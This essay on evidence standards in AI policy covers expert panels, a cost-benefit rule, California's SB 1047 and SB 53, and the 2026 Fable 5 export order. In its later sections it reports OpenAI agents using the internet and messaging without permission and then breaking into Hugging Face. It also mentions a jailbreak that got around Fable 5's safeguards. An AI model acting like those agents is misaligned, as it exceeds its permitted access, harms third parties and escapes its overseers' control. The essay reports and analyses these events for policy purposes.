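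The panel lists seven subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs, its use in biological attacks and whether existing rules work. But these are gaps in the evidence, and a reader still can't tell where members disagreed. In one passage, the panel contrasts a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young Americans in exposed jobs with Danish data that show almost no effect. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but a report that recorded dissent would also have given the other possible explanation, which is that the studies differ. The American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, and the studies may differ in other ways too.

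Suppose a panel of 40 considers the claim that current models substantially help novices to make biological weapons. Twenty-eight members support the claim, eight think the evidence is too weak, and four think the wording understates the danger. The panel could accurately report "broad consensus", but it could also do so if all 12 dissenters thought the evidence was too weak, in which case a minister might make a different decision. The panel can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the number of members who hold each view, with a sentence on each group's reasons and the evidence that would change their minds. It can leave out names so that governments and employers can't pressure individual members.

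Tucker and colleagues also recommend fixed terms for confidence, which would make clear how likely a panel considers an outcome. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone could sign that sentence whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two.

### Developers' data and political choices

Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warns about developers designing their own safety tests, yet bases its own claims about AI's capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This criticism is only partly fair. Most of the benchmark scores the panel quotes come from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the estimates of how fast task lengths are growing come from METR. Neither group develops frontier models, though both depend on developers to some extent. OpenAI,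 for example, paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the three benchmarks the panel uses to illustrate progress.

The panel describes GPQA Diamond, a subset of the multiple-choice benchmark discussed earlier, as "a PhD-level scientific reasoning test" and reports that the best models get about 95% right. Salaudeen and colleagues had warned against interpreting GPQA scores this way. Independence from developers would not have prevented this mistake, but a reviewer who specialised in measurement might have caught it.

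Other critics think the panel's subject is too political for a purely scientific mandate. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that decisions about what counts as an opportunity or a risk always reflect political assumptions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who build them.

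Like the IPCC, the UN panel aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it sometimes prescribes policy anyway. It wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to cover more languages and cultures. It also suggested that a fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General might help poorer countries, and called a UN-based forum "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. These may be good ideas, but a UN body has an interest in the outcome when it recommends a larger role for the UN. At the launch, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. That is a legitimate conclusion for a politician to draw, but it was not one of the panel's scientific findings.

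### Shorter reports

An annual report can't keep up with AI, so both international panels also publish shorter documents. The International AI Safety Report issued two updates in autumn 2025, between its first and second full editions. The UN panel finished its first thematic brief in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

The brief drew criticism within weeks. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure to align the models, when it should have concentrated on the company's poor oversight. Yann LeCun similarly attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering mistakes and doesn't think they point to an existential risk, according to the Hungarian news report *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra*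 (Infostart, 2026).

Both explanations can be true, because a model can behave in a way nobody wanted and a company can fail to contain it. But they suggest different remedies. Governments should fund research on how models come to pursue the wrong goals if alignment was the main problem, or tighten containment standards and hold the company liable if it was poor oversight. A brief could explain which facts would favour each explanation, such as whether ordinary security measures would have stopped the attack.

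### Joint papers and open letters

Scientists can publish faster if they don't wait for anyone to convene them. In September 2026 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, published a joint paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Agreement between prominent academics and senior people at rival companies is informative because they have different interests, but less so if they all already held similar views about AI's dangers.

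In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes the international body they proposed, which would set containment standards for models with advanced hacking skills and keep a register of serious incidents. The signatories also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

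An official can't tell from a signed letter how widespread its view is. Four hundred signatures would show near-unanimity among the people asked if the organisers approached 450, but if they approached 10,000, most declined or ignored the request. Signatories also choose themselves, and someone who agrees with nine-tenths of a text can only sign or not sign. Organisers could make letters more useful by publishing how many people they asked and by asking those who refused why they did so.

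Two joint papers in *Science* show how much the message depends on who writes it. In 2024, 25 authors led by Bengio warned of extreme risks and urged governments to prepare for them. In the article discussed earlier, published a year later, 20 authors led by Bommasani called for policy based on stronger evidence. The computer scientist Dawn Song signed both. The papers don't contradict each other, but a minister who read only one would get a different idea of what scientists want depending on which one it was.

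### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani thinks that AI has plenty of bodies that produce evidence and a few that summarise it, but none that tries to bring scientists to agreement. He proposes that the NeurIPS conference do this. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, and most subfields of AI take part. He wrote before the UN panel was formed, and later added that the panel's role might be in jeopardy because of remarks by President Trump.

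He suggests three inexpensive trials. A standing working group could meet throughout the year and report at the conference. Organisers could create a special track for papers that survey scientists' opinions or explain why studies conflict. They could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference to see whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

Bommasani wants the conference to begin with technical questions. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but nobody has settled which tests qualify. Researchers also disagree about whether computing power should determine which models a law covers. Some favour computing-power thresholds, some call them a poor proxy for risk, and others would combine them with other measures. A conference could at least establish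 how reliable each measure is and what it would cost.

Bommasani argues that policy belongs at NeurIPS because the conference already accepts papers on it and has often expanded its scope, though many researchers would disagree. In response to those who think the field is too divided, he points out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first. People who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For instance, most experts already accept that the dangers of openly released models should be judged by marginal risk, even though they disagree about how large it is.

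The proposal's more serious problems are funding and expertise. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money and that their employees help to run it. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this, but an agreed threshold could cost a company billions, whereas a paper affects only a few careers. Machine-learning researchers also have no special knowledge of virology, labour markets or law, so NeurIPS would be a poor place to settle whether AI makes a biological attack more likely, though a reasonable one to settle which tests are sound.

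### Should governments wait for consensus?

The history of the ozone layer suggests that governments don't have to wait for scientists to agree before they act. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers still disagreed about its cause in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Stronger evidence that CFCs were responsible arrived within months, and in 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them.

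When governments acted in 1987, most experts already accepted the basic chemistry of ozone depletion and disagreed largely about how much damage to expect and how soon. The problem was also unusually easy, because CFCs came from a small number of companies and substitutes were within reach.

The history of climate policy is a reason not to expect too much from consensus. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said that unequivocal detection of a stronger greenhouse effect was unlikely for at least a decade, yet governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. By 2021, when the IPCC called human influence on the climate unequivocal, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by more than half since 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, whose reports informed the Kyoto and Paris agreements. But giving up coal and oil was still costly, even after scientists agreed.

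AI resembles the ozone case in that few companies build frontier models, and the climate case in that it has no ready substitute and many people profit from it. AI is in a worse position than either case on loss of control, because experts don't yet agree on the basic mechanism by which control would be lost.

Requiring consensus is still defensible. It stops ministers from choosing whichever scientists support a policy they already wanted, and costly rules are more likely to survive a change of government if the opposition accepts the evidence for them. But a strict requirement gives a veto to any group large enough to prevent agreement, including one paid by an industry that only needs to keep the controversy going, as the tobacco companies did.

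A government can get some of the benefit of an expert panel without giving dissenting members a veto. It can ask the panel to rate the strength of the evidence and the level of expert agreement separately, then decide what combination is enough for each kind of measure. For example, it might require companies to report incidents even when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but require much stronger evidence and agreement before banning a model.

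## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

A government that wants stronger evidence for a ban than for a reporting duty still has to decide how strong the evidence must be for each. A minister who never states a standard still applies one by approving some measures and refusing others. People who disagree about the standard often accept the same studies, but some worry more about acting too early on weak evidence and others about waiting too long for stronger evidence.

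### Strong evidence before costly rules

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the 2024 article discussed earlier, recommends that governments have strong evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further. In a post quoted by Casper and colleagues, he argues that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, and that most discussion of that risk is still hypothetical. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also advise governments not to commit themselves based on speculative estimates.

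The best argument for waiting for stronger evidence is that a rule's costs begin at once and are fairly certain, while its benefits depend on whether a guess is right. Statutes are also hard to repeal, because the companies and auditors that have adapted to them then have reasons to keep them. And legislators who don't yet understand how a harm would happen may regulate the wrong thing. For example, a law that covers only the largest models does nothing about a small, specialised model that helps someone design a virus.

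Governments have acted too soon on other risks. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. Officials were reasonably concerned, but a few more months of observation would have shown that the virus wasn't spreading.

Casado's version treats the existing rules as a neutral starting point that needs no evidence of its own. But legislators wrote those rules for other technologies, and nobody has shown that they are adequate for AI. His firm also invests in AI companies, so it would gain from a long delay in new rules.

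### Why a high standard can fail

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed toward harms that are easier to study. Developers can easily find openly prejudiced statements in a model's output and train the model to avoid them, but it may still associate certain groups with certain ideas in subtler ways. Researchers also tend to study the problems they know. Western work on fairness, for example, often concentrates on race and gender and can miss divisions of caste, religion and language in India. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore neglect some harms for reasons unrelated to how serious they are.

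Evidence is scarcest for harms that have never happened. As Transformer points out, if all goes well there will never be direct evidence of an AI catastrophe. It adds that a government that waits for a clear warning may then need 24 months to pass a law. By then, at the slower growth rate given earlier, AI agents could complete tasks about eleven times as long as they could when the warning came.

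A standard can also be so vague that opponents of regulation can always claim it is unmet. The 2024 article listed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague" and note that a detailed taxonomy already existed when the article came out.

They also present three unlabelled statements that call for more evidence before acting. One comes from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI bill in California. The statements are hard to tell apart, but this doesn't by itself show that the 2024 letter was wrong, because people who oppose a needless rule use much the same words as people who want to delay a necessary one. The doctor was wrong because strong evidence against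 tobacco already existed in 1965. The evidence that people could lose control of AI is much weaker.

People can also demand evidence before acting on harms that are already happening. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, dismissed action on AI discrimination, saying there had not been "massive evidence" of it. A legislator who hears such a phrase should ask how much evidence would be enough.

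### Precaution

Precaution means acting against a serious threat before science has settled whether it is real. The best-known version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest because it lowers the standard of evidence for the harm but still requires the measure to be cost-effective.

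A stronger version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a product, as medicines law does with drug companies. A frontier developer would have to show that its model was safe before releasing it. The case for this is strongest when a mistake would be permanent, because people usually learn to manage a technology by trial and error, and they could not recover from such a mistake and try again. In a 2014 paper that Casper and colleagues cite, Nassim Taleb and others reserve the principle for risks of irreversible, system-wide ruin, so it would not apply to chatbots that give bad legal advice.

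The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution gives no guidance when every option carries a risk. Blocking a model might prevent an attack, but it could also delay a medicine or leave defenders without a tool for finding flaws in their software. Developers would also struggle to prove a model safe using tests that it can recognise as tests. A strict burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban, even if nobody had voted for one.

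### Common ground

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing some rules. Narayanan and his co-authors, in a follow-up to the 2024 article published in *Science*, acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. They advised policymakers to use policy to gather more evidence when it is weak, rather than do nothing.

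The *Science* article also recommended stronger defences against threats that exist with or without AI. For example, more secure software would stop ordinary hackers as well as those using AI, so a government can justify spending on it without first deciding whose forecast about AI is right.

The article left open how much evidence a government should require before it imposes a costly rule. It called for future work on the relationship between evidence and action.

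### Does the type of rule matter?

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which govern how developers work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence may justify delaying a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce the missing information. They propose 15 such measures, including model registration and incident reporting.

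A government might require developers to register any model whose training costs more than a set amount. Cost is a poor measure of danger, so the rule would cover some harmless models. This would create some unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues consider negligible compared with the risks. If the government banned all models above that amount instead, covering harmless ones would be a much more serious error.

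In response to the objection that even process rules are burdensome, Casper and colleagues argue that leading developers have already promised to take many of the same steps. This makes the rules less burdensome but also less beneficial, because requiring a company to do what it already does prevents little harm. The benefit comes from binding companies that would otherwise break their promises or never make any, and the rules may burden those companies more.

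Opponents also fear that the information will lead to lawsuits and stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not need protection from knowledge. This is a strong reply to the concern about legislation, but an honest company could still face expensive lawsuits over a document that a court misunderstands. Legislators can limit that risk when they write the rule.

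### A decision rule

Simple arithmetic can test whether process rules deserve a lower standard. A government should act if

p × r × L > C

A rule is worthwhile if p is at least C / (r × L), where p is the chance that the harm occurs in a given year without the rule, L is the loss if it occurs, r is the share of the expected loss that the rule would avert, and C is the rule's yearly cost.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a major AI-enabled cyberattack would cost $500 billion, and a rule requiring safeguards would avert 30% of the expected loss at a cost of $2 billion a year. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attack is above a threshold of $2 billion ÷ (0.3 × $500 billion), or about 1.3%. One group of experts puts that chance at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, so they disagree about whether to adopt the rule. The table applies the same calculation to other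 measures.

| Measure | Share of loss averted | Yearly cost | Threshold | Which camp accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | 10% | $20 million | 0.04% | Both |
| Expensive safeguards | 30% | $2 billion | 1.3% | The worried camp |
| Official tests that delay every release | 10% | $1 billion | 2% | The worried camp |
| One-year halt to new frontier models | 80% | $100 billion | 25% | Neither |

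Both camps accept the reporting duty although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. A government could adopt it without settling their dispute, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument. But the official tests, which are also a process rule, need stronger evidence than the safeguards, which are substantive. The standard should therefore depend on how much burden a rule imposes and how much harm it averts, whatever its type. Process rules often impose little burden, so the distinction is a useful guide, but a government would be wrong to treat a long approval procedure as mere paperwork.

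The result for the reporting duty also depends on the figure of 10% for the share of expected loss it averts. Reports prevent harm only if someone acts on them. If the duty averted less than 4% of the expected loss, the sceptical camp should reject it. If the expensive safeguards averted only 3%, their threshold would rise to 13%, and even the worried camp should reject them. Public arguments about AI regulation concentrate on p, but r can matter just as much, and there is often less evidence about it.

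Officials must also check that the probabilities cover the same period. A threshold of 1.3% a year corresponds to about 13% over ten years. A survey answer of 5% by 2100 is only about 0.07% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Someone who compared that 5% directly with the 1.3% threshold would wrongly conclude that the risk exceeds it.

The rule makes the question easier, because a minister only has to judge whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is above or below 1.3%. It doesn't overcome Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can reliably estimate such chances. If the minister can't tell from the evidence which side of 1.3% the chance is on, they can look for a measure with a lower threshold.

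### Acting now or waiting for a study

Suppose the minister thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right. If the worried camp is right, the expensive safeguards avert $15 billion of expected loss a year, for a net gain of $13 billion. If the sceptics are right, they avert only $0.15 billion, for a net loss of $1.85 billion. The expected net gain from acting is therefore $5.575 billion a year.

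If the minister knew who was right, the government would adopt the safeguards only in the first case. This would be worth half of $13 billion, or $6.5 billion a year. That is $0.925 billion a year more than the expected value of deciding now. This expected gain from learning something before deciding is called the value of information.

If the government can easily repeal the rule, it should act while the study is under way. Compared with waiting for the result, it gains an expected $5.575 billion in the first year, and it can drop the safeguards if the sceptics turn out to be right.

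The choice is harder if the rule is permanent. Over the study year and n later years, acting immediately is worth 5.575 × (n + 1) billion dollars, and waiting one year is worth 6.5 × n billion. Waiting is worth more only if n is at least seven, or at least eight if the government discounts future gains by 5% a year. A delay is therefore easier to justify for a law that will last decades than for one that new technology will soon make obsolete.

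These figures assume that the study settles the question, which studies of AI risk rarely do. Suppose it identifies the right camp 80% of the time, and its result favours the sceptics. The minister should still give the worried camp a 20% chance of being right, which makes the safeguards worth an expected $1.12 billion a year. The government should therefore act whatever the result, and has no reason to wait for it. In this example, a study could change the decision only if it were right more than about 87.5% of the time. An official who proposes a delay should say which result would change the decision and how likely the study is to produce it.

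A cheap process rule can also be worth adopting for the information it produces, even if it prevents no harm directly. If a $20 million reporting duty had even a 1-in-40 chance each year of showing which camp was right, its expected benefit would be $23 million for each later year in which the government could use the answer. But even many reports of minor incidents might never settle how likely a major attack is.

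### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation becomes unstable when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and the government values each life at $1 million. L is then $800 trillion, and the threshold for the expensive safeguards falls to about 1 in 120,000 a year. In LEAP, the median superforecaster's estimate of such a disaster was 0.1% by 2030, or roughly 0.02% a year, about 24 times the threshold. Even the one-year halt would be justified, because it would cost $100 billion and avert an expected loss of $128 billion.

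Supporters of precaution could reasonably say this proves their point, since even a group known for low estimates should want strong measures. But the halt's advantage would disappear if it also delayed treatments that would have saved 28,000 people, and nobody knows the effects of a halt that precisely. Ministers shouldn't treat a conclusion as the result of a calculation when such small changes in the guesses behind it can change the answer.

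Extinction is even harder to include, because it would also prevent every future life, and people disagree about how to value those lives. Some losses, such as the loss of democratic control or privacy, have no agreed price. A minister can leave these out of L and weigh them separately, as long as the published figure is labelled as excluding them. The formula also treats a guaranteed loss of $1 million as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion, but a government may prefer to pay extra to avoid a disaster the country could not recover from.

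The formula also doesn't account for who pays and who benefits, so a rule can pass the test even if its costs fall on small companies and its benefits go mainly to large banks. And r could be negative, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect for restrictions on AI development. In that case, spending more on the rule makes things worse.

Finally, p changes as models improve. A government that used this year's figure for a ten-year law could underestimate the risk, or overestimate it if defences improved faster than attacks. It can repeat the calculation each year, though this helps only if it can change the law.

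### California: a veto, a report and a law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that it would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down models under their control. According to Transformer, the bill required companies to make and follow plans but did not dictate their content. It was therefore largely a process rule, though liability made it more serious than a paperwork requirement.

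Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he rejected a solution not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of how their capabilities were developing. He also had objections that more evidence of danger would not have answered: the bill set strict standards even for basic uses of a large model, and by ignoring smaller models it could give the public a false sense of security.

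Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped draft it, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. He complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true, because a bill can be too strict with some models and ignore others that matter. A better criticism is that Newsom didn't say what finding would have persuaded him to sign, so the bill's supporters could not know what evidence to look for.

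Newsom then recruited the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others to carry out the analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared the following June. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes its approach as "trust but verify", with public disclosure, reporting of harmful events, and thresholds that adapt as AI changes. Newsom had asked for evidence before acting, but the report urged early action to limit harm that might be irreversible, according to Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*. Li and another of the report's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had company ties of the kind discussed earlier,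 and Cuéllar has since agreed to join Anthropic.

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Evidence of risk accumulated in the meantime, since several developers adopted extra safeguards in 2025 after failing to rule out that their models could help novices make weapons. But both bills relied on safety plans, and requiring developers to publish them is a small enough burden that the evidence available in 2024 could have justified it. The delay probably mattered more because it produced a law that the governor and more of the industry could accept. The absence of an AI catastrophe in California during that year is weak evidence that the delay was safe.

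### Washington: an order lifted within weeks

The US Commerce Department acted much faster against Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June the company had released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to get around some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

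The government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws.

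In the decision rule, the main dispute was about r. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model the company tested could do the same. If so, attackers could have used another model, and the order averted almost no harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and it ran the tests after the order, so officials could not have relied on them on 12 June. But officials could have run similar tests themselves in a day or two. Some officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Their evidence is unclear, and Anthropic disputed it.

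The order had drawbacks besides lost sales. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that this could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, the company had also promised to report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on future releases. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In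 Focus, argues that the reversal shows how hard it is to restrict one model while similar ones remain available. The reversal could equally show that the order worked as pressure on the company.

The best defence of the order is that it was temporary. If officials feared an attack within days, they had a reason to act first and investigate afterwards, and they did lift the controls after investigating. But that defence holds only if the investigation was honest and outsiders can check it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Nobody outside the government can tell what the evaluation found or how strong the evidence had to be.

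The government also treated similar products differently. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for export controls on other models with comparable abilities. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reports that it did ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, but this was only a request. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

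The two governments' standards of evidence were close to the reverse of what the burden of each action would suggest. California's governor asked for more evidence before accepting a bill that consisted largely of safety plans, while federal officials shut down a widely used product within days of one company's warning. An order is easier to withdraw than a statute, which explains part of the difference, but not why the federal government never published its evidence, even after the emergency had passed.

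Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* observes that both sides accept that a government may restrict dangerous AI. They disagree about how serious a flaw must be, who decides and on what evidence. Anthropic and its partners have since begun to draft a scale that would score jailbreaks on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. The first score measures marginal risk and would have been the most useful fact to have on 12 June. Companies can help to design the scale, but the government should decide which score justifies withdrawing a product, because the companies would bear the cost of a strict threshold.

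## Writing rules that produce evidence

In June 2026 federal officials had to judge the Anthropic jailbreak within days, and no law had required anyone to measure beforehand how much such a flaw would help an attacker. Laws can prepare for such decisions by requiring developers to produce information before an emergency and hand it over. Casper and colleagues recommend process rules for this purpose when evidence is weak. These rules are hard to draft well because a developer can comply with many disclosure duties and still reveal very little.

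### Fifteen measures and the gaps they fill

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that would be useful whichever AI risk turns out to matter most. The table groups them by what governments currently lack.

| What governments lack | Measures that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Staff who can test models and interpret results | An AI institute |
| A list of the most capable models and how developers built them | Model registration; a description of each model's intended uses, behaviour and scale; records of computing power |
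| Evidence about dangers and safeguards | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security; shutdown procedures |
| Evidence about what happens in use | Monitoring reports after release; labels on AI-generated content; incident reports |
| A way to check what developers report | Access to the documents; comparison of documents in court; whistleblower protection |

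Nine of the measures only require a developer to document something. The shutdown measure, for instance, requires a developer to record whether it has a procedure for shutting down its models, so a company without one could comply by saying so. That admission would be valuable if someone read it and asked the company why it had no procedure.

Casper and colleagues want two further measures to keep the documents from becoming a formality. Authorities would get the full documents while the public would get redacted versions, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with its competitors'. A company that skipped a test its rivals all ran would then look careless in a lawsuit, but if every developer skipped the test, the comparison would help the defendant.

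Some of the measures are much more useful together. Suppose a developer reports 10 serious incidents one year and 20 the next. If people used its models five times as much in the second year, the rate of incidents fell by 60% even though the number doubled. Calculating that rate requires the usage figures from a monitoring report.

### What the law now requires

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions to see which of the measures each had adopted. The EU ranked first and entirely lacked only the comparison of documents in court, which no jurisdiction had. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and only the EU fully required incident reporting. The counts give every measure equal weight and depend on the researchers' reading of each law. They also leave out the American states, which have since been more active than Congress.

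| Jurisdiction | Measures adopted by February 2025 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 in full, 5 in part | Duties on developers of general-purpose models enforceable since August 2026 |
| South Korea | 3 in full, 5 in part | AI Basic Act in force since January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 1 (its AI institute) | No AI statute that makes frontier developers register models, allow tests or report incidents |
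| United States (federal) | 1 (its AI institute) | A voluntary accord, with no agreement in Congress on a binding law |
| California | Not assessed | SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York | Not assessed | RAISE Act: safety and reporting duties from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Not assessed | SB 315: audits from 2028 |

Mandatory audits would help fill the gap in independent assessment, but they would achieve little if a developer could choose and pay a lenient auditor. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address who may verify or audit AI systems. AP reports that the leading proposals in Congress include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports.

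SB 53 requires large developers to give different information to different readers. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the model report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how any outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can say so. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the report.

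Other information goes only to the state. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial intelligence models* requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is valuable because companies' internal models can be more capable than anything they sell. The office also has a confidential portal for incident reports, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

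According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

Few people will see the incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From 2027 the public will get an anonymised yearly summary. So few companies build frontier models that a summary detailed enough to be useful may make it easy to guess which company had the incident.

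The duties could also produce only paperwork. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Two developers could therefore measure the same risk differently, leaving no way to compare their results. The flexibility also has a benefit, because a test written into a statute in 2025 might already be obsolete.

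### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these duties because so much about it is public. The table relies mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for September, on MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents were using the internet and exchanging messages without permission |
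| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage, made some repairs and later resumed the tests |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published theirs |
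| 25 September | OpenAI said it had notified dozens of other organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models |

About eight weeks passed between OpenAI's first internal sighting and its public statement. The company says the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about the message board or understand the significance of what the agents were doing. It conceded in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). This looks more like a failure to pass on information than a cover-up.

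Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had some of the missing information. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. According to National Law Review, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no account of the breach describes harm close to that scale.

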